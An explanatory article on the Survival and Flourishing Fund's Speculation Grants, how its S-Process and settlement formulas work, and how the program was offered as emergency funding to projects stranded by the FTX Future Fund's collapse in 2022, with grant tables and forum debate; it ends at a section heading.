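# SFF Speculation Grants and their use as emergency funding after the FTX collapse

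## The fund, its regular grant round and the gap that FTX left

Speculation Grants are fast charitable grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). People called Speculators each have a budget and approve requests alone, and SFF's regular evaluators judge the grants only afterwards. SFF started the program in 2022. In November of that year, the FTX Future Fund, a much larger grantmaker with similar interests, collapsed along with the crypto exchange that funded it, and SFF offered Speculation Grants to projects that had lost money.

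### SFF and its donors

SFF describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications from organisations concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, finds independent people to assess them, and recommends where donors should give. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity Tallinn had funded. The mathematician Andrew Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its method of choosing grants.

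SFF calls a donor whose money a round allocates a Funder. Other Funders have joined Tallinn in some rounds, including the crypto entrepreneur Jed McCaleb in 2020 and 2021 and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz in 2026. The yearly sums below through 2024 are totals of the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 figure is from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a breakdown on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the 2026 figure is from SFF's home page.

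| Year | Total, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 19.4 |
| 2022 | 18.1 |
| 2023 | 42.3 (including 9.6 through a separate program, Lightspeed Grants) |
| 2024 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 34.3 |
| 2026 | 63.6 (Main Round only) |

When FTX failed, SFF was directing about $18 million a year to grants. Most of the money now goes to work on AI (about $29 million of the 2025 total), and biosecurity is a distant second.

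### How a regular round works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its regular grant round the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes a round in which six evaluators, called Recommenders, advised two Funders.

Each Recommender first gives every applicant a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do given how many dollars the applicant already has. The curve normally slopes downward because the first dollars pay for the most urgent things. An algorithm then cycles through the Recommenders, each time allocating a little of one Recommender's assigned money to the applicant whose next dollar would do the most good according to that Recommender's curves. This simulation produces a table of provisional grants. The Recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss,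 talk them through, revise their curves and rerun the simulation, until their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile, the Funders set and adjust how far they defer to each Recommender, and in the 2023 round they could also correct the final amounts.

An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. Two Recommenders, Ann and Ben, each have $30,000 to direct, and a lab and a library have applied. Ann loves the lab and thinks the library is decent, while Ben sees no value in the lab. The table lists the points they each assign to every successive $10,000.

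| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann on the lab | 20 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann on the library | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben on the lab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the library | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

Ann goes first and gives $10,000 to the lab, which she values at 20 points, against 12 for the library. Ben gives his first $10,000 to the library. On her second turn, Ann funds the lab again, because she values its next $10,000 at 14 points and the library's second at 11. Ben funds the library again. By Ann's third turn, she values the lab's next $10,000 at only 8 points and the library's third at 10, so she funds the library. Ben gives his last $10,000 to the library too. The lab ends with $20,000 and the library with $40,000.

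Now suppose Ben persuades Ann that the lab has little use for a second $10,000, and she cuts the value she gives that money from 14 points to 8. The lab's grant falls to $10,000. The same would happen if Ann kept her original numbers but the Funder trusted her less and let her direct only $10,000 of the $60,000.

If the two opinions had been averaged before any money was spent, the lab would have received nothing, because its first $10,000 averages 10 points and even the library's sixth $10,000 averages 11. Under turn-taking, Ann can fund the lab whatever Ben thinks of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this. It says that the system generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over those that excite everybody, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion.

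The case for this design is that an odd but good project needs to convince only one well-informed person. The risk is that one enthusiastic but mistaken person is also enough. SFF has some protection against that, though it takes time. Recommenders can argue each other out of a view, the Funders make the final decision, and a Recommender who still objects can publicly disendorse a grant (nobody did in the first round of 2023).

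In its *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022), the Survival and Flourishing Fund set an application deadline of 30 August and aimed to distribute the money by the end of November, about three months later. The evaluators had no obligation to consider late applications, so a project that ran short of money in September might have to wait for the next year's round. Even a favourable recommendation does not guarantee a grant, which can still fall through if the Funder finds the logistics too difficult or slow.

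### A faster channel

SFF added its quick route in 2022, before FTX went bankrupt. SFF and Tallinn picked about 20 volunteers, then called Speculation Grantors, and SFF gave each a budget. The budgets totalled about $4 million, or roughly $200,000 each, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Critch designed the process and its software with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025), the route is for somewhat time-sensitive requests that cannot wait a few months for the next round.

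Because one person can approve a Speculation Grant, it avoids the slowest part of the S-Process, where several people have to read, meet and revise. The other Recommenders also can't object beforehand. SFF warns that these grants "may or may not align" with its long-term vision, since individuals rather than a committee choose them. The next S-Process round then values each grant, and SFF raises or lowers the Speculator's budget accordingly.

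The early grants on SFF's list were small and varied, ranging from $10,000 for Number Champions to $250,000 for Silent Cry, Inc. Recipients included mathematics programs, a cave exploration society and a Language Model Safety Fund. Nothing in the list suggests that SFF was preparing for the sudden loss of a major funder.

### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund operated on a larger scale. It launched in late February 2022 as a philanthropic arm of FTX, the crypto exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded and ran. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022), published in *Fortune*, reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for work on AI worth about $20 million, according to its own update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). By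 1 September the total had reached $160 million.

The June figure alone is about seven times what SFF distributed in the whole of 2022, and more than thirty times the Speculators' original budgets. No version of the Speculation Grants program could have replaced it. But most of the Future Fund's money was in a few large awards. Forty-one grants and investments of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million. The other 221 totaled about $22 million, and 119 of those were below $50,000, so an emergency funder with a few million dollars could reach many of the smaller recipients.

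The Future Fund was also fast, for much the same reason as the Speculation Grants. It had given more than 100 "regrantors" discretionary budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. They found the projects, and the fund's staff screened each proposal, mostly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. By June, regrantors had made 168 of the fund's 262 awards. People were arranging their careers around this money. One regrantor found a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and proposed to pay him to work full time on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the proposal in less than a day, which let Leach choose that work over a pending offer from a law firm.

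The Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter on Thursday 10 November 2022. Reynolds (2022) reported the resignation the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the same day. In the letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grant commitments, and that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses that had financed it.

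### Who was stranded

Projects that had been promised money but not yet paid might already have hired people or turned down other offers, and now the money was not coming. Projects with partly paid grants had a similar problem. In the best-documented case, a sister foundation called Building a Stronger Future had promised $5 million to the news organisation ProPublica. Kahn reported that the first instalment had arrived in February 2022 and that the next two, due in April 2023 and April 2024, were on hold. ProPublica said it would use other resources to continue the work, which would have been harder for a new two-person research group.

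Other projects had already received the money but could not be sure they would keep it. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate collects assets for the creditors and may demand the return of payments the company made before the bankruptcy, which is called a clawback. Gifts are particularly exposed under American law because the company received nothing of comparable value in exchange. A charity could therefore have a year's budget in the bank and good reason not to spend it, yet might not look short of money to an outside funder.

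Other projects had spent their FTX grant, or were about to run out, and had counted on another. Nobody owed them one, but the expectation was reasonable enough. The Future Fund paid its regrantors partly according to whether it later funded the projects they had seeded, and in June it listed about $25 million of further grants as likely. It is hard to say how many projects were in this position, because there is no record of renewals that had not yet been promised.

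Many of the people affected also had no charity of their own. They relied on a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status. SFF's grant lists have a separate "receiving charity" column for this reason. The Language Model Safety Fund, for instance, received its Speculation Grants through the Players Philanthropy Fund. The arrangement saves a small team from setting up a legal entity, but it complicates a clawback. The sponsor is the legal recipient of the gift, so a demand to return one project's grant affects a charity that houses many others.

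The largest example was Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and other projects. Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* that FTX asked the bankruptcy court in November 2023 to approve a settlement worth more than $22.5 million with the American charity. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, the two charities' combined payment was $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They assured donors that new gifts to their projects would not go towards the settlement. They also announced that they would turn those projects into independent organisations, partly because FTX's collapse had made the drawbacks of housing so many together much more obvious.

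### How the clawbacks ended

Most recipients either settled with the FTX estate or did not have to return money. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), by the court-appointed examiner, recorded more than 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX group. The estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without going to court. Its lawyers had started with the largest gifts and worked down, and concluded that pursuing the smallest would probably cost more than it recovered.

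In the *FTX Examiner Report*, Open Philanthropy's note for affected charities, a member of the foundation's legal team knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and could not tell what cutoff the lawyers were using. Some disputes reached a judge. The *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, issued by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware on 27 February 2026, concerned a suit against the Goodly Institute, which had acted as a fiscal sponsor for an SFF grantee in 2023.

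In November 2022, project directors had to decide within weeks whether to keep paying people, without knowing whether or when the estate would ask for the money back. SFF's round for that half-year had closed to applications in August. The Speculators could still approve grants, and Tallinn doubled their budgets, as *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* announced. Open Phil opened a separate call for affected grantees.

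## How a Speculation Grant is requested, approved, paid and settled

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps one application open all year, for urgent and non-urgent requests alike. Applicants use it to ask the Speculators for a grant now and to enter the next S-Process round. SFF warns them: "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less." The Recommenders who evaluate the grant months later still need the full application.

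An applicant can file when no round is open. Filing before the next deadline still helps, because Speculators who back a late applicant wait longer for SFF to settle the grant and refill their budget. The applicant also needs charity status or a fiscal sponsor. By March 2026, according to SFF's general FAQ, charities in most countries and companies in four could apply, but an independent researcher without a sponsor still could not. The Future Fund, by contrast, had paid many individuals directly.

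### Approval and payment

Speculators decide alone, but SFF expects them to tell one another what they have approved. In February 2025 there were about 40 speculators, with roughly $20 million between them. Tallinn or an SFF advisor picks them, according to SFF's rules for the 2026 round. They can stay anonymous, but 18 have let SFF publish their names, including Critch and Habryka, the AI researcher David Krueger, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

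An approval can in principle come about a week after the request, but SFF promises no date. Most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month, according to the 2026 FAQ. A Speculator may wait to see who else applies, because approvals count for a round until 14 days after its application deadline.

Tallinn supplies the money, which does not pass through the Speculator. Charities receive it from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose host sends out gifts on the donor's advice. Grants to companies go through a separate body, Survival and Flourishing Corp. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells charities to expect payment about 20 business days after approval, but the donor-advised fund's checks can add one to three months.

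On those figures, an applicant receives the money about five weeks after applying in a fast case and about five months after in a slow one. A regular round takes six to eight months from its announcement to its recommendations, and payment comes later. A Speculation Grant therefore usually saves months, but a charity that can't make next week's payroll also needs other help.

### An advance, or extra money

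When the next round ends, SFF applies the grant deduction. If Speculators have already given an applicant Y dollars and the total recommended in the round is Z dollars, the applicant receives a further Z − Y dollars, or nothing if Y is greater than Z. The table shows the result for a hypothetical applicant with a $50,000 Speculation Grant.

| Round recommends (Z) | Paid after the round | Total received | Extra because of the Speculation Grant |
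|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The applicant receives the larger of Y and Z in total. The Speculation Grant increases that total only if Y exceeds Z, in which case the gain is Y − Z. Otherwise, it is an advance on money the applicant would have received anyway.

Both cases occurred in the first round of 2022, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) published the Speculation Grants alongside the results. The Language Model Safety Fund had already received $340,000 when the round recommended $582,000, which left $242,000 to pay. The Foresight Institute had received $80,000 and the round recommended only $15,000, so it kept the $80,000 and got nothing more. By default, SFF would not deduct the remaining $65,000 from Foresight's grants in later rounds.

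An advance is a small favour to a charity with reserves. But a charity without reserves may have to lay off its staff in January and have nothing left for Recommenders to fund in the summer. The arithmetic above does not account for this, because it assumes that Z would have been the same without the early money.

### Settling the Speculator's account

SFF explains the other half of the accounts with a hypothetical example in which a Speculator, Alice, has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. SFF makes the grant and cuts her budget to $150,000. It also records an impact future, an entry that will later add money back to her budget. The amount depends on what Tallinn's Recommenders think of the Beta Institute in the next round.

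To find out, SFF runs the S-Process simulator again in an "evaluation mode", with any other Funders removed. The most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round counts as $1, and no dollar can count for more. On that scale, the simulator adds up the value of the first $50,000 it recommends for the Beta Institute. The total is the grant's first-dollar value, which is $33,000 in SFF's example.

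Tallinn then chooses a settlement budget, the total that SFF will add back to all the Speculators' budgets for the grants in that round. The rest is division and multiplication:

- normalising factor = settlement budget ÷ total first-dollar value of all the grants
- settlement value of a grant = its first-dollar value × normalising factor

In the example, the factor is 3, so Alice's grant settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

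A factor of 3 is generous to her, because any grant with a first-dollar value above a third of its cost would have left her with more than she started with. Tallinn can be stricter by setting the settlement budget equal to the amount the Speculators granted. Their combined budget then stays the same size, and each Speculator gains only if their grants have an above-average first-dollar value relative to their cost. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have each granted $50,000 and Tallinn puts $150,000 into the settlement. If their grants have a combined first-dollar value of $75,000, the factor is 2.

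| | First-dollar value | Settlement value | Change after the $50,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $40,000 | $80,000 | +$30,000 |
| Bob | $25,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Carol | $10,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |

Some Speculators also serve as Recommenders and could otherwise influence the value of their own grants. SFF recuses Alice by deleting her numbers from the simulation when it values her grant, so she can't refill her own budget by rating the Beta Institute highly. The recusal doesn't remove any influence she had on the other Recommenders by talking to them while they were revising their curves.

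The settlement tests whether Alice predicted the Recommenders' opinions. It comes months after the grant, when there may be few results, and SFF generally does not track what grantees do afterwards. The formula also does not account for what would have happened without her. She earns as much for advancing $50,000 to a charity that was certain to get $500,000 as for finding an equally valued charity nobody else had noticed. So a Speculator who wants a bigger budget has good reason to back safe favourites early. This incentive does little to help discover new projects, but it suits a program that has to get money quickly to organisations the Recommenders already like.

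### The long-shot objection

On 4 December 2022, a commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Effective Altruism Forum post about the program raised the opposite concern, that it could encourage risky grants. The commenter asked about a project with a 10% chance of looking far better than everything else in the next round. Such a project might be a bad idea because it could also cause terrible harm by accident. If a grant's value can't fall below zero, a harmful grant reduces the Speculator's budget no more than a worthless one, so a Speculator who wants a large budget may fund the project. SFF's published formula has a cap on a dollar's value but no stated penalty for harm.

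The commenter had co-written *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a post about schemes in which people back charitable projects and later sell the credit to a funder who likes the results. Credit for a catastrophe sells for nothing, the same as credit for a project that achieved nothing, so backers can gain from good outcomes without being penalized for harmful ones. In the post's example, a project that "everyone believes" is harmful on balance can still attract money because its credit might turn out to be valuable.

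A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this would work at SFF. Suppose Speculators make n grants of equal size g, and Tallinn sets the settlement budget at n × g. If the grants are all about equally good, each settles at about g. Now suppose one Speculator backs a long shot instead. With probability p, it turns out far better than the rest and receives nearly the whole settlement budget. Otherwise it receives nothing. On average it returns about p × n × g, which is more than g whenever p × n is greater than 1. With 20 grants and a 10% chance, the long shot returns about twice as much on average as an ordinary grant.

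The objection is right about the formula, but it holds only if the winner is worth far more than the other grants. If Recommenders still see some value in the other 19, the long shot doesn't receive the full n × g. If each of those is worth a fraction r of the winner per dollar, the winner's settlement falls to n × g ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r). Here is the same gamble, with 20 grants and a 10% chance, for several values of r.

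| Value of an ordinary grant relative to the winner (r) | Settlement if the gamble succeeds | Average return on the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20g | 2g |
| 5% | 10.3g | 1.03g |
| 10% | 6.9g | 0.69g |
| 50% | 1.9g | 0.19g |

The gamble is worthwhile only if the winner is worth more than about 20 times as much as an ordinary grant. Gaps that wide may happen, but a Speculator would be rash to count on one. The long shot also has to look like a winner by the next round, a few months away. Few projects will have shown by then whether they are great successes or disasters, so the Recommenders will mostly judge the same prospects the Speculator did, including the risk of harm.

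Alice also faces restraints outside the formula. She cannot spend any of her budget on herself, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes the budget as a spreadsheet entry showing how much it plans to listen to her. Her recommendations don't bind SFF, which also reserves the right to change the settlement rules if it notices problems. A grant that the Recommenders rate poorly can damage her reputation and the applicant's. These restraints protect reasonably well against someone exploiting the rules, but much less against a Speculator who sincerely believes in a dangerous project. That risk comes with letting one person approve grants and would remain even if SFF scrapped the settlement.

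The forum post drew only two comments, and SFF answered neither there. One possible fix comes from the discussion under the commenter's earlier post, where a reader suggested reducing people's rewards from good projects if they had also backed a harmful one. SFF could do this more easily than an open market because it keeps all the budgets. But heavy penalties would also deter Speculators from backing risky projects that deserve money.

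The Future Fund's staff screened regrantors' proposals for potential harm before paying. According to the fund, this had stopped a few proposals by June 2022. When it launched regranting, the fund gave regrantors about six months to use their budgets and steered them away from charities that the usual effective altruism funders already supported (FTX Future Fund, 2022), whereas SFF's settlement rewards Speculators just as well for choosing such charities.

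### Scott Aaronson's $200,000

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, was an early Speculator who paid little attention to what the Recommenders might like. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (Aaronson, 2022), posted on his blog on 20 January 2022, he gave readers a week to pitch charities to him in as little as a paragraph. He would commit part of his $200,000 budget to a charity if it then filed SFF's full application, nothing disqualified it and no other Speculator funded it first. The charity had to be registered in the United States or Britain. He did not plan to focus on AI risk, which he thought other people at SFF already covered well.

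Aaronson received more than twenty pitches. The director of the Summer Science Program asked for $13,000 to buy 13 chemostats, devices for growing microbes under steady conditions. A former pupil recommended a state boarding school in rural Maine that Aaronson had never heard of. On 4 February, fifteen days after the call, Aaronson announced nine grants in *Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant WINNERS!* (2022), all for pre-university education. The last column below gives SFF's published recommendations for the first S-Process round of that year.

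| Recipient | Aaronson's grant | Recommended in the round |
|---|---|---|
| Canada/USA Mathcamp | $57,000 | not listed |
| AddisCoder (Ethiopia and Jamaica) | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Maine School of Science and Mathematics | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Eugene Math Circle (Oregon) | $30,000 | not listed |
| Summer Science Program | $13,000 | not listed |
| MISE Foundation (Ghana) | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Number Champions (Britain) | $10,000 | not listed |
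| Bridge to Enter Advanced Mathematics | $10,000 | not listed |
| Powderhouse (Massachusetts) | $10,000 | not listed |

Aaronson conceded that climate change and pandemics were more important, but argued that he knew this field well enough to pick good programs that other donors would miss. He also reasoned that a large global health charity might not bother to fill in SFF's form for $20,000, while a maths program that might close without the money certainly would.

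The procedure did not require Speculators to reserve fast grants for urgent needs, though some recipients had them. The Eugene Math Circle had just lost its funding, and the grant would keep it going for another year. Mathcamp wanted Covid tests so that it could meet in person that summer. The director of Bridge to Enter Advanced Mathematics had told Aaronson that a rapid grant was less relevant to his organisation, which wasn't short of cash, but it still received $10,000.

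The Recommenders were much less keen. They recommended a total of $15,000 for the three recipients on the round's list, compared with the $70,000 Aaronson had directed to them, so $55,000 of his amount was extra money under the deduction rule. The six recipients missing from the list may also have received recommendations, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund says the list contains most of the recommendations, not all. The camps were competing with projects such as Redwood Research, an AI safety lab for which the same round recommended $1.27 million, so the low figures don't show that the camps taught badly.

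If the settlement followed those opinions, Aaronson would have got little of his budget back. SFF's rules allow a Speculator to spend everything on causes the Recommenders don't value and accept a smaller budget afterwards. The settlement also didn't count some of the grants' benefit. Aaronson wrote later that year, in *Win a $250,000 Scott Aaronson Grant for Advanced Precollege STEM Education!*, that a family foundation had read about the nine grants and asked him to help it give another $250,000 in the same field.

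## Using the program as emergency funding, November 2022 to spring 2023

Aaronson made his Speculation Grants in February 2022, the month the Future Fund launched. By November the Future Fund no longer existed, and SFF was offering Speculation Grants to people who had been counting on Future Fund money for their salaries.

### Two announcements

The first of two Effective Altruism Forum posts, *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*, appeared in November 2022. It announced that Tallinn was doubling the Speculators' budgets because of the sudden need, and suggested that FTX grantees apply. Critch wrote the second, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, which the EA Forum (2022) dates to 3 December. It introduced the program to a general audience, after many organisations had emailed SFF to ask about faster funding. Critch reported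 about 20 Speculators with a combined budget of about $10 million, up from $4 million at the start. He also wrote that SFF had never announced itself on the forum before, so he evidently didn't count the November post.

Doubling $4 million gives only $8 million, and Critch did not explain the other $2 million. The budgets may have already grown to about $5 million before Tallinn doubled them, and a generous settlement after the first round of 2022 could have caused that growth. There were still about 20 Speculators, so the average budget rose from about $200,000 to about $500,000.

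### Applying from a stranded project

SFF's rule on charity status excluded many individuals who had lost FTX money. When someone asked about this under the November post, another forum user suggested that individuals try Nonlinear, a small organisation that had set up an emergency fund, or Open Philanthropy, which could pay them but had little staff time. Individuals with a host organisation could still receive grants. In the autumn of 2022, for example, SFF gave a Speculation Grant to Elizabeth Van Nostrand "c/o Lightcone", with the Center for Applied Rationality as the receiving charity.

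Applicants to SFF did not have to show that they had lost anything when FTX failed, so people who had distrusted FTX early and never taken its money could apply on the same terms as those who had. Another commenter had worried that if these people ended up worse off than those who took the money, it would teach everyone else a strange lesson.

Stranded projects used SFF's ordinary form. The table compares the dates SFF had set, well before the collapse, for its second round of 2022 with those in its *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*.

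| | Second round of 2022 | First round of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to request fast money | 23 August | 23 January |
| Most decisions on those requests | 7 September | 7 February |
| Most fast money paid | 11 October | 14 March |
| Regular grants paid | end of November | end of May |
| Most that one Speculator could approve | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The columns are almost identical apart from the months. SFF gave the Speculators more money for the emergency but kept the ordinary timetable. A project that applied on the last day could expect an answer in about two weeks and payment in about seven. 14 March was four months after FTX filed for bankruptcy and only eleven weeks before the regular grants were due.

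A project that applied earlier could be funded much sooner, since SFF said that money could arrive as early as a week after the request. An organisation that applied in late November and quickly found a willing Speculator might have had the money before Christmas. SFF's rules for the round made organisations that missed the January date ineligible for fast money, which seems inconsistent with Critch's description of a program that could speed up requests "at any time of year".

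Applicants in December also did not know when the regular round would be. A commenter asked Critch for a rough date so that charities short of money could decide whether to request a Speculation Grant or wait, but got no answer there.

The $200,000 limit applied to each Speculator, and SFF warned that the amount would probably be lower. A project could receive more if several Speculators backed its request, but replacing a lost $1 million would have taken at least five of them, so the program suited small and medium-sized gaps.

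### Nonlinear and Open Philanthropy

Nonlinear announced its emergency fund on 13 November, two days after FTX's bankruptcy, according to the EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*. A forum digest supported by Rethink Priorities described the fund as being for FTX grantees who would be substantially helped by less than $10,000 of bridge funding. That amount might cover a month or two of one person's pay. A separate AI Safety Microgrant Round opened the next day with $6,000, enough for three grants at the $2,000 maximum. Another digest, the *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022), described both budgets as comparatively small and invited readers to donate.

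Open Philanthropy was far larger, but it had just paused most of its new grants for work on the long-term future. It expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month while it reconsidered its standards, with exceptions for urgent and clearly strong requests. So even projects that had never dealt with FTX had fewer places to seek funding that month.

Open Philanthropy's call for affected grantees, which Bastian Stern posted on 16 November, covered biosecurity, AI risk and building the effective altruism community. It invited people who had never received their promised money, people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors, and anyone else whose funding the collapse had disrupted. Those who still had plenty of money could apply too. Few Future Fund grantees worked on global health or animal welfare, and Open Philanthropy staff contacted some of them individually.

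Open Philanthropy's application form took much less work than SFF's. One applicant reported that the instructions were to write nothing new and attach whatever the project had originally sent to the Future Fund, and that the form had two short boxes for describing the grant. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply by the applicant's own deadline, or within six weeks for non-urgent requests, though borderline cases could take longer. Someone who applied on the first day could hope for an answer by the end of December.

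Open Philanthropy planned to judge these requests by its usual standard of cost-effectiveness, which it expected to raise, while giving some weight to stability and continuity. It warned that it might turn down "a sizeable fraction". A Speculation Grant from SFF needed the support of only one of about 20 Speculators, so a project that fell just below Open Philanthropy's standard had a reasonable chance of getting one, provided it had a charity to receive the money.

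Fast grants and quick answers did not fully resolve the fear of clawbacks. One commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy could promise to cover any FTX money that grantees later had to return. The commenter reasoned that most would probably never have to return any, so the promise might cost little and would let people keep working. Another commenter replied that insurance attracts lawsuits. You might not sue a penniless student who negligently breaks your leg, but you will if you learn that the student is insured, and you will hold out for a larger settlement. FTX's lawyers could reason the same way about an insured charity.

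The same person still thought the idea had merit, because replacing the whole grant treats the loss as certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project holds $100,000 from FTX and has a 20% chance of having to return all of it. Replacing the grant costs $100,000, while insuring it costs $20,000 on average. Even if the insurance doubled the risk, the average cost would be $40,000. In November 2022 nobody could estimate the real risk with much confidence. Open Philanthropy's staff said they did not expect to offer such a guarantee and encouraged worried grantees to apply anyway.

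About five months after the call, a commenter asked how many grants it had produced and how large they were. Nobody answered under the post, but SFF publishes Speculation Grants by name and amount alongside the results of each round.

### Who received the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists six Speculation Grants totaling $667,325. Lightcone Infrastructure received $400,000, and a program of Rationality Meetups received $140,000. The Center for Election Science and Pronatalist.org received $50,000 each, while Van Nostrand and the Oxford China Policy Lab each received just under $13,700.

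On SFF's timetable, most of the fast money in this round should have gone out by 11 October, a month before FTX's bankruptcy. These six grants therefore mainly show how the program worked in normal times, not how it helped FTX's victims. SFF does not date the individual grants, so one or two could have come later.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists eleven Speculation Grants worth $2.17 million for the next round. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, appears twice because it applied separately for its FAR Labs program.

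| Recipient | Speculation Grant | Recommended in the round | Left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church Lab Meiosis Team | $401,000 | $700,000 | $299,000 |
| FAR AI, for FAR Labs | $380,000 | $1,063,000 | $683,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $315,000 | $116,000 | $0 |
| PIBBSS, on intelligent behaviour in living and social systems | $200,000 | $460,000 | $260,000 |
| FAR AI, general support | $170,000 | $2,028,000 | $1,858,000 |
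| AI Governance Project, Center for Strategic and International Studies | $155,000 | $291,000 | $136,000 |
| BERI-CHAI Collaboration | $150,000 | $631,000 | $481,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | $140,000 | $492,000 | $352,000 |
| Roman Yampolskiy's group, University of Louisville | $115,000 | $274,000 | $159,000 |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $75,000 | $379,000 | $304,000 |
| Topos Institute | $69,000 | $69,000 | $0 |
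| Total | $2,170,000 | $6,503,000 | $4,532,000 |

The total was more than three times the previous round's, and the median grant rose from $50,000 to $155,000. Given the $200,000 limit, the Church Lab team, which works on cell biology, must have had at least three backers. Speculators probably approved most of these grants after the collapse, but the list does not show whether they approved any in October.

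It is much less clear whether the money reached people who had lost FTX funding. SFF's results don't mention FTX losses. GovAI and the AI Objectives Institute received their grants through Effective Ventures and the Goodly Institute, both of which later faced claims from the FTX estate. But those claims were against the fiscal sponsors, which could have received FTX money for other projects. Nothing in the results connects the other nine grants with FTX.

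SFF already knew several of the recipients. In the previous round it had recommended $653,000 for Topos, $524,000 for FAR AI and $168,000 for BERI-CHAI, a collaboration with an AI research centre at Berkeley. These groups could have lost FTX money, but the settlement also gave Speculators a reason unrelated to FTX to back groups that the Recommenders had recently liked.

The listed grants total only about a fifth of the Speculators' $10 million and about 1.4% of the $160 million that the Future Fund had awarded by September 2022. The total may be low because few eligible projects applied, or because Open Philanthropy helped the strongest ones first. Speculators could also save their budgets for later, and some of their spending may be missing from the list.

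### New money or early money

One commenter on the November post welcomed the larger budgets as a way to cover urgent obligations. Another replied that, as far as they knew, SFF's main budget was not growing. In their view, Tallinn was letting the Speculators spend more of the next round's money early, which would help with urgent needs but not replace what the field had lost.

This was a real concern because SFF expected to distribute about $10 million in the first round of 2023, roughly the same as the Speculators' combined budgets. In theory, the Speculators could have promised the equivalent of the whole round before the Recommenders finished their work.

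For the recipients on the list, the commenter was mostly right. Ten of the eleven grants were no larger than what the round recommended, so they were only advances. The exception was GovAI, which kept $199,000 more than the round recommended, about 9% of the speculation grant money on the list. In the previous round, the only such excess was $3,645, for the Oxford China Policy Lab.

Yet the recommendations listed for the round as a whole add up to about $20.5 million, twice what SFF had expected. SFF's estimates tend to run low, but the previous round had exceeded its estimate by much less, reaching about $9.5 million against an expected $8 million. In this round, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, joined Tallinn as a second Funder.

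SFF did not say how much of the listed amounts came from each of the two Funders, so it is unclear how much more Tallinn himself gave. If his share stayed near $10 million, the increase came from the Future of Life Institute, and the commenter was right about Tallinn's money. If he gave well over $10 million, some of the early payments added to what he would otherwise have spent. He might have given more because the Future Fund's failure had left good projects without money, or because the Recommenders liked more of the applicants. Whatever the split, the field received more from this round than the commenter had reason to expect.

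The $199,000 is also a minimum for the extra money that Speculators provided. SFF's incomplete list may omit organisations that received a Speculation Grant in December but no recommendation in the spring, and their whole grants would have been extra money. In early 2022, Aaronson allocated $130,000 of his $200,000 to six recipients missing from that round's list. A few Speculators with $500,000 budgets who chose similarly could have added several times GovAI's excess.

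## Judging the grants afterwards, and what the program became

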